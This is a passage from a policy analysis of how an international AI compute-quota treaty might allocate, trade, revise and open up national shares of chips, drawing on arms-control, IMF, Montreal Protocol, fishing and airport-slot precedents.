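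The United States has already treated such transfers as a threat. According to CSIS, one aim of the Diffusion Framework was to stop advanced chips from reaching China through third countries. If quotas were freely tradable, much of what the United States now calls smuggling would be legal. The naval powers avoided this problem in 1922 by banning all transfers of warships to foreign navies.

**Trade within a country or an alliance.** Companies in one country could trade with one another without changing any national total, which would remove most of the security objection. Allies could also trade with one another under a fixed total for the alliance. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces let NATO and Warsaw Pact countries adjust their tank limits as long as the total for each group did not rise. Such trade would also help medium-sized economies combine their quotas for a large project. The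 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that these countries could together have enough compute to build frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. Poor countries outside any alliance would lose most from limiting trade to allies, since they could not sell to the highest bidder without choosing a side.

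**Leases only.** When a lease ends, the owner gets its quota back, but the lessee keeps any model it trained, and training can take only a few months. The lessee would also still have the chips, and somebody would have to make it switch them off. If AI hardware doubles in performance every 1.9 years, a three-year-old chip is only a third as fast as a new one, so a three-year lease is close to a sale. A one-year lease gives the owner a real chance to change its mind.

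**Limits on total holdings.** A treaty could let each state hold at most 120% of its original quota. Under the equal-weight formula, the American share could rise to about 41% and the Chinese share to 18%. If neither country sold any of its quota, the American share would stay between 1.9 and 2.7 times the Chinese share. The registry could enforce the limit automatically by rejecting any transfer that took a buyer above it. The limit would also reduce demand for quotas, lowering the price poor countries received for theirs.

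**Approval of each transfer.** A council could review each transfer and stop the dangerous ones. But if the United States and China both had a veto, each would probably block the other's purchases, and smaller countries would have to lobby both. A six-month review would also waste a good part of a chip's useful life. The council could save time by reviewing only large transfers.

One-year leases with limits on total holdings look the most practical. They would let poor countries earn money from quotas they couldn't use, and no committee would have to judge each buyer's intentions. Outright sales could still be allowed inside a country, where the government could set its own rules.

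### Renting compute abroad

A company can use another country's compute without buying chips or quota, by renting time in a foreign data centre, sending its data over the internet and downloading the finished model. The chips never cross a border, so customs officers have nothing to record. If a treaty counted compute by location, the host country's quota would cover the chips, and the registry would show no transfer.

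This trade is already large. ByteDance's 628 megawatts of leased capacity in Malaysia could run around 480,000 H100s, at about 1.3 kilowatts each including cooling. That is almost half of what Chinese companies had bought through official channels by the end of 2025. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* calls for developing the rental market into a financial market for compute, modelled on the spot and forward markets for commodities. Customers in a spot market buy for immediate use, while those in a forward market agree today on a price for later delivery.

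Renting computing power to a rival gives it less than selling it quota would, because the host can cut off the customer and still has the chips in its territory if the treaty collapses. Inspectors can also visit the data centre. But none of this helps once the customer has downloaded a dangerous model, and the download may take only hours.

Poor countries might prefer hosting data centres to leasing out their quotas, because hosting also brings construction work, tax revenue and some skilled jobs. A country without enough electricity could still lease its quota to a neighbour that had enough.

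A ban on selling quotas would achieve little if companies could still rent foreign chips without restriction. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Malaysian quota could rent chips in Malaysia instead, and an American company could do the same in India. To prevent this, a treaty would have to count rented compute against the quota of the customer's country, at least for large customers. Cloud companies would then have to report who their large customers were and how much compute each used, as the American rule of November 2026 has begun to require for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

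## How shares would change over time

Shares of the world's compute would change after governments signed a treaty, even if no country sold or leased any quota, because chips wear out and the type of limit determines how many new ones each holder may add. Better software would also let holders do more with a fixed quota. Eventually a government unhappy with its share would ask for a different one, and the treaty would need a rule for handling such requests.

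### How production quotas shrink a lead

Suppose a fraction d of a state's chips wears out each year, and the state may add q units a year. Then

stock next year = (1 − d) × stock this year + q

The stock stops changing when losses equal additions, which happens at q ÷ d. This level doesn't depend on the starting stock, so a state that begins with almost nothing ends up with as much as a rich state with the same production quota. In the example below, a quarter of all chips wear out each year.

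| Years after signing | State A, adding 20 a year | State B, adding 12 a year | Compute ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 95 | 19.5 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 2 | 91 | 27 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 86 | 36 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Eventually | 80 | 48 | 1.7 to 1 |

State A always has the larger production quota, but its tenfold lead halves in the first year. A stockpile ceiling of 100 for A and 10 for B would keep the ratio at 10 to 1 throughout the treaty. Each state could only replace what wore out, so A would buy 25 units a year and B 2.5. China would therefore have a strong reason to prefer production quotas, and the United States to prefer ceilings, even if the numbers on the first day were the same under both systems.

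A production quota would also start to matter quickly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) finds that electric power was the most common constraint on new AI compute in 2024 and 2025, but that chip manufacturing is becoming the tightest constraint in 2026.

The wear-out rate is hard to predict. Owners often retire chips that still work, because newer ones do more per watt. If a treaty made new chips scarce, owners would keep old ones longer. With d at 10% instead of 25%, the ratio after four years would be 2.8 to 1, and the two states' combined stock would eventually reach 320 units instead of 128. A treaty that limited only production would therefore let chip owners partly determine the world's total compute. Drafters could add a ceiling on the total and use production quotas to control how fast shares change.

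### Re-rating the unit

A quota in H100e would keep the same limit on computing power as chips improve, unlike the chip count promised to the UAE, which allows more computing power with each new generation. But an H100e quota needs an official table of how many H100e each chip model counts for, and someone has to keep it up to date.

Changes to the table of chip ratings would change shares. Suppose a country is at its limit of 1 million units, and a technical committee decides that the old ratings gave too little credit for fast memory. If the new ratings count half the country's compute as 30% larger, the country is 150,000 units over its limit without having bought anything. The committee could apply new ratings only to chips made afterwards, but owners would hold on to the old, underrated chips.

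The Montreal Protocol has dealt with a similar problem since 1987. It weights each tonne of a gas by its "ozone-depleting potential", which is 1 for the refrigerant CFC-11 and 10 for halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers. Members can revise these numbers by the same vote that changes the limits. However, a chip's usefulness depends on the software it runs, unlike a gas's effect on ozone, which is determined by chemistry.

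Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, 100 units of compute four years from now could do what takes 6,400 units today. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations to be more capable by the time an agreement takes effect, and their proposal allows members to change the limit afterwards. If progress continued at the same rate, members would have to cut the limit to 10<sup>23</sup> in a little over two years to hold capability steady. The proposal also restricts research on algorithms, which should slow this progress.

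If every country had the same algorithms, better software would help them all in proportion to their compute. Members would need to lower the cap but could keep the shares the same. A country eight months ahead in software, though, would get twice as much from each chip, so if it also had twice as much compute as a rival, its effective advantage would be 4 to 1. It's hard to see how a treaty could correct for this, since the leader would have to reveal its best methods to be rated on them.

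### Expiry dates and New START

The simplest way to force a revision of the shares is to give the treaty an expiry date. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed in 2021, days before the treaty was due to expire. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) notes that this left the two countries with no treaty limits on their nuclear arsenals.

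The Trump administration has said that it wants a wider nuclear arms agreement that includes China, whose arsenal has more than doubled since 2010. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (2025) reports that many observers consider multilateral nuclear arms control indispensable in the long run, but describes it as impractical for now. A ratio agreed between two powers can become unacceptable to one of them if a third expands its arsenal. A compute treaty limited to the United States and China would have the same weakness if, say, the Gulf states expanded their computing power quickly outside it.

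An expiry date protects a government from being stuck with a bad share, but it also lets a government that expects to do better without limits wait for the treaty to end. During the last years of a compute treaty, countries that expected it to lapse would have reason to build chip factories and power stations, which take years to finish, so that they could install equipment and chips as soon as it did. Inspectors would have to watch the construction of factories as well as their output.

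### The 85% vote at the IMF

The IMF reviews its members' quotas at least every five years. Any change needs 85% of the votes, and a member's own quota can't change without its consent. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so it can block any change alone.

In 2010, member governments of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to double total quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota shares to fast-growing economies whose shares were too small. The US Congress did not approve the package until December 2015, and it took effect the following month. The next review ended in 2020 without an increase. In 2023, members agreed to raise every quota by half, which left shares unchanged, and postponed deciding whether to realign them.

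The 2010 agreement was possible partly because the total was growing, so nobody had to give up money, only a share of a larger sum. A growing cap would help with compute in the same way. If the United States holds 72 units of a cap of 100, and the cap rises to 150 with all the new units going to others, the American share falls to 48% without the United States switching off any chips. With a constant cap, the same change in shares would require it to give up 24 units. A treaty meant to slow AI would probably keep the cap fairly constant, so shares would be hardest to change under the treaties that restrain AI the most.

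A high threshold also makes small differences in shares matter. If votes followed the equal-weight formula, China would have about 14.7% of them, just too few to block a decision that needs 85%. Chinese negotiators would surely insist on a slightly larger share or a threshold of 86%.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol has a much faster procedure. Expert panels assess the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years. Members can then tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covers, if possible by consensus and otherwise by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries. The change binds every member about six months later, without ratification. Adding a new gas requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

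The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries only to halve their CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1990 members agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

These adjustments changed the total and the timetable, but they did not move production from one industrialised country to another, because each country's limit was a percentage of its own past level. The protocol is therefore good evidence that governments will accept quick votes on a cap, but almost no evidence that they will accept them on shares. A compute treaty could let a majority lower everyone's limit by the same percentage after a technical report, and require wider consent to change shares. The United States and China would probably still demand a veto over both decisions.

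### Fixed shares in EU fishing

EU governments set a new catch limit for each fish stock every year, but under a principle called "relative stability" they have hardly changed the national shares since 1983. They based those shares mainly on each country's catches from 1973 to 1978, with extra for regions that depended on fishing. Countries can swap quota with each other during the year.

Fixed fishing shares mean that ministers don't have to argue over them every year. They also remove any reason to overfish before a review, since nobody expects a new baseline. But the shares become steadily more out of date. Britain had 9% of the cod quota in the English Channel and France had 84%, which British fishermen resented for decades. A large change came only when Britain left the EU and negotiated the gradual transfer of a quarter, by value, of what EU boats had been catching in British waters.

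Another problem with fixed shares is that an EU fisheries minister can get more fish for the home fleet only by raising the total catch limit. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found in 2016 that ministers had set limits about 20% above scientific advice on average from 2001 to 2015. In a compute treaty with permanent shares, every member whose companies wanted more chips would likewise press for a higher cap.

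### Automatic updating by formula

A treaty could instead recalculate each share from new data every few years without a vote. This is straightforward for population and GDP, but existing holdings are a problem because after the first allocation they depend on the quotas themselves.

Take the formula that gives equal weight to holdings, population and GDP, and suppose that every state fills its quota. At the next update, each state's share of holdings is simply its previous quota share:

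new share = ⅓ × (old share + population share + GDP share)

The United States starts with 34%. If population and GDP shares stay the same, its share falls to about 21% at the first update, 17% at the second and just under 16% at the third, and then approaches 15%. China's share rises from 15% towards 17% and passes the US share at the third update. A formula that seems to protect existing holdings would therefore stop doing so in practice after a few updates. To prevent this, drafters could keep using holdings from the original baseline date and update only the other two criteria.

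If poor countries left part of their quotas unused, the American share would fall more slowly, because American companies would hold more of the chips. With a weight of one third on holdings, a country that left 30 units of its quota unused would lose up to 10 units at the next update, so it might buy cheap old chips and leave them idle to protect its quota.

### Holding out and leaving

Who benefits from a deadlock depends on what happens by default. At the IMF, the old shares continue, so members with too large a share gain from delay. With an expiry date, delay helps whoever would do best in a race. Under the production quotas in the table, delay helps State B, whose relative position improves every year without a vote. Negotiators may therefore care more about the default than about the voting threshold.

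Plan A leaves much of this open. An online critic of AI Futures Project objects that the plan explains how countries could destroy each other's data centres but gives no procedure for settling disputes without doing so. In the scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both countries ban it. The critic argues that governments would hesitate to make their economies so vulnerable without knowing how they would settle disputes. A co-author of the scenario replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would accept a better proposal.

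Changing shares also affect when a state would want to leave. State A's lead is largest on the day of signing, so if it is going to quit, it should do so early. State B does better to stay for some years and leave once it has caught up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspectors can find out whether a state has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He would start with narrow obligations, concessions that each side can reverse, and fixed withdrawal periods. Reversible concessions would make signing less risky, but they would also make it easier to leave.

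### The odds of a collapse

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan, gives the deal about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. This estimate summarises a colleague's supplement on the deal's decline, and Friedman quotes it as roughly 48%. If the risk were the same every year, a 50% risk over ten years would mean about 7% a year, or 29% over the first five.

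That figure is a judgement about a treaty unlike any that exists, so its exact value means little. The record of arms control gives some support for pessimism. Uppsala University (2026) finds that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and that verified compliance has declined for thirty years.

The same Plan A author puts the chance of a great future at 95% with ten years of Plan A done well, 50% with ten years of a simple slowdown enforced by compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown. The first two figures apply only if the slowdown lasts, and the supplement puts the chance of that at only about 50%.

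### What each side would hold the day after

Under Plan A, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build its in Canada. If the deal broke down, neither could defend its chips there, so each would be expected to destroy them as it left. Both would then rely on "cold storage", a smaller agreed stock of chips kept at home and divided in roughly the same proportions as compute was before the deal.

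Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the shares for a collapse in 2040.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All compute, if nobody destroys any | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Cold storage only | 80% | 8% | 12% |

If the destruction went as planned, the American lead over China would jump from less than 2:1 to 10:1. Forethought worries that this would weaken China's threat to punish American cheating, since carrying it out would put China further behind. Beijing could also fear that Washington might one day welcome the deal's collapse. Negotiators could divide the cold storage 35:20 instead, but China would then come out of a failed deal with far more relative power than it had before, and American negotiators would foresee this. China would also keep the algorithms that the deal had made public.

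If neither side destroyed its chips, the danger would come more from the amount of compute than from its division. Plan A lets the world's compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. It also estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Using that estimate, Forethought calculates that one that would have lasted a year at the start of the deal would last about two weeks after a collapse in 2033, and less than a day after a collapse in 2040. A government that feared a rival was about to start an intelligence explosion would have very little time to check.

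Forethought therefore leans towards stopping the growth of hardware first and letting software improve slowly. It accepts that this has a safety drawback, because large models with readable reasoning are probably easier to control than smaller, more efficient ones. But members could still raise the cap later if software proved the more dangerous route, whereas lowering a cap that started high would mean persuading owners to destroy data centres and factories they had already paid for.

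## Whether quotas would protect today's leaders

If negotiators based compute quotas on existing holdings, they would turn what may be a temporary lead into a legal right. A leading country would keep its share even if others could otherwise have overtaken it. Its companies would also earn extra profit, because the cap would make their chips scarce. A newcomer couldn't catch up by building faster or spending more, since the leaders would already hold most of the quota.

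The American lead is recent. According to Federal Reserve figures, the United States and China had almost the same known AI computing capacity in January 2020. The lead also depends partly on factors that other countries could change. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the profitability of data centres and found that the speed of construction and power connection matters most. The United States and the UAE rank highest in their model, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, while building a year faster would lift India from fifth to second. Setting quotas from a baseline date would make the current order permanent. It would also hurt some American allies, since Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large AI data centres in operation.

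Countries with few chips would have some reason to suspect that quotas were really meant to protect the leader. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one purpose of the Diffusion Framework was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that limits on compute began as a way to prevent misuse of AI and became a way to slow China down.

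### Whether the lead would grow without a cap

Defenders of a quota based on holdings can reply that followers might do even worse without one. If the United States keeps taking 78% of new compute, as it did in the first half of 2026, and sales keep growing at their recent rate, its share of all compute sold will rise from 72% to about 77% in two years. Europe 2031 assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have only about 11% by 2030, despite their very large building plans.

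China's own chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. By then Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it would produce about 100 times as much compute. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in memory equal to ten times its domestic supply, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

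A lead in compute may also help produce a bigger one. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) argues that the country with the most compute can run more of the experiments that lead to better models. AI Futures Project fears that a race would end with a few people, or even one, controlling the only superintelligent AI systems. American companies are not offering to wait for their rivals, and Anthropic has urged democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

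A frozen share is better for a follower only if it cares mainly about its position relative to the leader. Suppose China's share would fall from 10% to 5% over two years without a cap. World compute would grow more than sixfold in that time, so China would have about three times as much as before. A Chinese hospital or software company would prefer that to keeping a 10% share under a cap, while a general worried about American military AI might prefer the cap.

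Some Americans worry instead that a cap would hold their country back. A commentary on the legal and security site Lawfare warns that American dominance in AI is not guaranteed and treats any agreement that might limit it with suspicion. Both fears could be reasonable, because a cap would protect the United States from being overtaken but also stop it from getting further ahead.

### How concentrated compute would be

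Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. The index is 10,000 if one holder has everything and 1,000 if ten holders have equal shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same score. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

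The table shows the index for the national shares calculated earlier, counting the EU as one holder. The second row shows the index if the cap were half of current holdings and the whole reduction came from the United States.

| Basis of quotas | Index | Equivalent number of equal holders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing holdings | 5,310 | 1.9 |
| Existing holdings, with the cut falling on the largest holder | 2,440 | 4.1 |
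| Equal weights for holdings, population and GDP | 1,510 | 6.6 |
| GDP | 1,300 | 7.7 |
| Population | 650 | 15 |

These figures leave out countries outside the four largest blocs, whose many small shares would probably add fewer than 100 points to any row. If the American share rose to 77% without a cap, the index would be about 6,000. By this measure, freezing today's shares would leave compute slightly less concentrated than an uncapped race would, but any of the other formulas would reduce concentration much more.

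Companies also hold leads, both in owning chips and in designing them. Chip ownership is much less concentrated among companies than among countries. Epoch AI puts Google's share at about 25% and the next four companies' shares at an average of 11.5% each, which gives a concentration index of at least 1,150. Chip design is more concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of all compute, according to Epoch AI, and that share alone adds at least 3,600 points to the index for chip design.

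A rule that weakens one kind of leader may strengthen another. Dividing the cap by population would cut the American quota to 4% but help Nvidia at first, because India and other countries would need millions of chips to use their new quotas. Giving the whole American quota to chip owners would preserve the national lead and strengthen Google, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing power, would pay more. An auction with a limit on each buyer could weaken Google without reducing the American share.

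The effect on chip makers would depend largely on who holds the quota. Under a stockpile ceiling, cloud companies would buy only replacements, and Nvidia and its competitors would have to cut prices to win those few orders. If chip makers held a production quota instead, buyers would compete for a fixed number of chips and Nvidia could raise its prices. Something similar happened when Japan agreed in 1981 to limit its car exports to the United States. The government divided the total among Japanese carmakers, largely by past sales, and they charged American buyers more for each car.

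### What a quota would be worth

A quota's scarcity profit is the part of the rent that the owner doesn't need to cover its costs:

scarcity profit per hour = rental price − cost of providing the hour

Suppose an H100 costs $34,000, and its share of the server, network and building adds another $17,000. To earn 10% a year over five years, the owner needs about $13,500 a year, or $1.54 an hour. Electricity might add 10 cents an hour, and staff and repairs another 10, for a total of about $1.75. Cloud companies mostly advertised H100s for $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. If the chip is always rented, the owner earns 25 cents to $1.25 an hour beyond the 10% return, or roughly $2,200 to $11,000 a year. If a fifth of the hours go unrented, the cost per rented hour rises to about $2.20, and an owner charging $2 would earn less than 10%.

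The cost of delay gives another rough estimate of a quota's value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over the centre's life. A company without a quota would face a similar delay, so it might pay about that much for a quota that let it start now. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) need over 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 100 megawatts run about 150,000 H100e, and the delay costs about $3,300 per H100e. If the data centre held only H100s, at 1.3 kilowatts each including cooling, the delay would cost about $6,500 per chip.

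The 50 cents an hour assumed earlier, or $4,400 a year, is within both ranges. But both estimates come from a market without a cap, so part of the profit they measure already exists. A strict cap could raise that profit a lot. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. At $1 an hour, free quota for Google's chips would be worth $44 billion a year, twice the earlier estimate.

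### Airport slots

Airlines have operated under grandfathered quotas for decades. A crowded airport divides its capacity into slots, each letting an airline land or take off at a certain time. Under the industry's worldwide guidelines, an airline that uses a series of slots at least 80% of the time keeps that series for the same season the next year. Unused slots go into a pool, and coordinators offer half of the pool to newcomers first.

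Few good slots reach the pool, because airlines take care not to lose them. At London's Heathrow, British Airways had about two-fifths of the slots in the 2000s and about half after its parent company bought the rival airline bmi in 2012. Newcomers can buy slots from other airlines, but Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one pair in 2016.

The American record is worse for newcomers. In 1986 the US government let airlines keep the slots they already held at four crowded airports and trade them. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that American and United increased their combined share of domestic slots at Chicago's O'Hare from 66% in 1986 to 87% in 1996, while the share held by airlines founded since deregulation in 1978 fell from 6% to 1%. The government had also held a lottery of about 5% of the slots for airlines with few or none, but many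 of the winners soon failed or merged with larger airlines. Ownership of tradable fishing quotas has also become more concentrated.

Low-cost airlines still grew quickly, mostly by flying from less crowded airports. Ryanair became one of Europe's largest airlines with a base at Stansted instead of Heathrow. A worldwide compute cap would leave newcomers no such alternative, so grandfathering could shut them out more completely than airport slots have.

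### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 fixed a group of leaders by a cut-off date. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty gave them a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member agreed to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

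No country has been added to the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India tested a device in 1974, more than seven years after the treaty's cutoff for recognition. India, Pakistan and Israel all refused to sign and built nuclear weapons outside the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first weapon three years later. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to sell India civilian technology again, although it still had not joined the treaty.

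Yet about 190 countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Many governments seem to have judged that a world with five legal nuclear powers was safer for them than one with twenty. The five have done less well at keeping their own promise to work toward disarmament. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, but none of the five has given up its weapons, and resentment over this led more than 70 countries to join a separate treaty banning them.

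Belfield accepts that critics could attack an NPT for chips as an unfair divide between countries allowed a dangerous capability and countries denied it. But the proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let any country that passes inspections buy advanced chips, not just today's leaders, and a country that fails could qualify later. The agreement would therefore be easier to join than the nuclear club, though it wouldn't guarantee anyone enough money or chips to compete.

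The NPT is also only partly reassuring, because most countries could do without nuclear weapons at little economic cost. Compute is useful to hospitals, factories and schools, so a country with a permanently small quota would give up much more.

### Catching up with less compute

A lead in compute matters less if followers can build equally good models with fewer chips. In July 2025, CNAS expected the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen if current trends continued. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In June, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been four months behind the best closed models since January, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. The leading open-weight models are Chinese. In July, after new releases from Moonshot AI and Alibaba, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*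 that the American lead had apparently shrunk to weeks. Brookings puts the lead at several months or more. Epoch's figure seems the safest guide because it covers several months of releases, while Chow wrote within days of the new ones, for a newspaper that Alibaba owns.

A four-month lag is much shorter than one would expect from the difference in compute. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, software makes each chip about 2.8 times as productive every year. If compute also grows 2.5 times a year, a developer's effective compute (its chips multiplied by their productivity) grows about sevenfold. A country with a seventh of the leader's compute should therefore be about a year behind. A four-month lag would be expected if the leader had less than twice as much compute.

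Part of the explanation is that American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and run their other products. Chinese developers have also learned from American ones. CNAS notes that DeepSeek released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, that R1 performed about as well, and that many people think it drew on OpenAI's know-how. One way to learn from a competitor is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. It helps a follower stay close behind but is less useful for taking the lead.

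The same arithmetic gives another argument against freezing shares, which is that followers would have to wait longer for each new capability. Under a fixed cap, compute would stop growing and followers could progress only through better software. If software progress continued at 2.8 times a year, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would be about 22 months behind instead of 12. The leader would also progress more slowly, so its advantage in effective compute would stay the same. If the treaty also restricted research on algorithms, followers would have to wait even longer.

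Even if Chinese and American models were equally good, the United States would have an advantage because it has more chips to run them. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares AI systems to employees and points out that, with roughly ten times the compute, the United States can put about ten times as many to work. Epoch AI estimates a similar gap in income, with China's six leading AI companies earning about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

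Open models would help countries with small quotas most, since these countries could use their whole quota to run AI rather than train it. CSIS saw a similar incentive in the Diffusion Framework, which would have applied American export controls to advanced models trained on American-controlled chips unless the developer published them. This gave the countries limited by the framework a reason to favour open models. But a treaty meant to prevent dangerous uses of AI might well restrict open models, as Plan A would.

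Plan A would rely on published research instead, which AI Futures Project expects would let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. But regulators would also steer companies towards improvements that secret projects couldn't easily copy, such as methods that work only at large scale or large collections of training tasks. Honest newcomers with little compute would also find these hard to use, which could make it harder for them to catch up. Publishing research is also risky because if someone published a way to build very capable AI on a few chips, compute quotas would no longer protect the leaders or anyone else.

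### Ways to let newcomers in

The airlines' experience suggests that a reserve for newcomers needs to be large and easy to use. A lottery of 5% of slots gave small airlines too few to build a network. Under the guidelines, an airline also generally stops qualifying as a newcomer once it would have seven or more slots a day at the airport, which limits how far it can grow. A compute reserve should let a newcomer reach the size of a serious developer before it stops qualifying. Regulators would also have to check who controlled each newcomer, as in the American spectrum auctions.

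**Use-it-or-lose-it rules** free quotas that holders have abandoned, but they can encourage waste. In early 2020, when the pandemic emptied their planes, some airlines kept flying them to protect their slots until regulators suspended the 80% rule. A chip owner could similarly protect its quota by running pointless computations. By the estimate above, this would cost about 10 cents an hour in electricity, much less than the quota was worth. Inspectors could check that chips were installed and switched on, but would find it much harder to judge whether the computations were useful. The rule would therefore work best against holders that never bought any chips, and these would mostly be poor countries rather than the leaders.

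**Shrinking shares.** A treaty could instead take back a tenth of every holder's quota each year and give it to newcomers. The original American quota would fall from 72% of the cap to 43% after five years and 25% after ten. If many countries shared the quota taken back, the concentration index would fall from about 5,300 to around 1,900 in the first five years. It would fall much less if the treaty auctioned that quota and American companies bought most of it. If a quarter of all chips wear out each year, owners could meet the cuts by replacing fewer of them, without switching off any working chips.

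Shrinking shares look the most effective of the three, because incumbents can't avoid them by staying busy, but they are also the hardest for the United States to accept. A time limit might be easier. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that limits last for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for safely resuming AI development. Followers would then know when the frozen shares would be reconsidered. They would still need real influence over that organisation, since the leaders could otherwise write conditions that only their own companies could meet.
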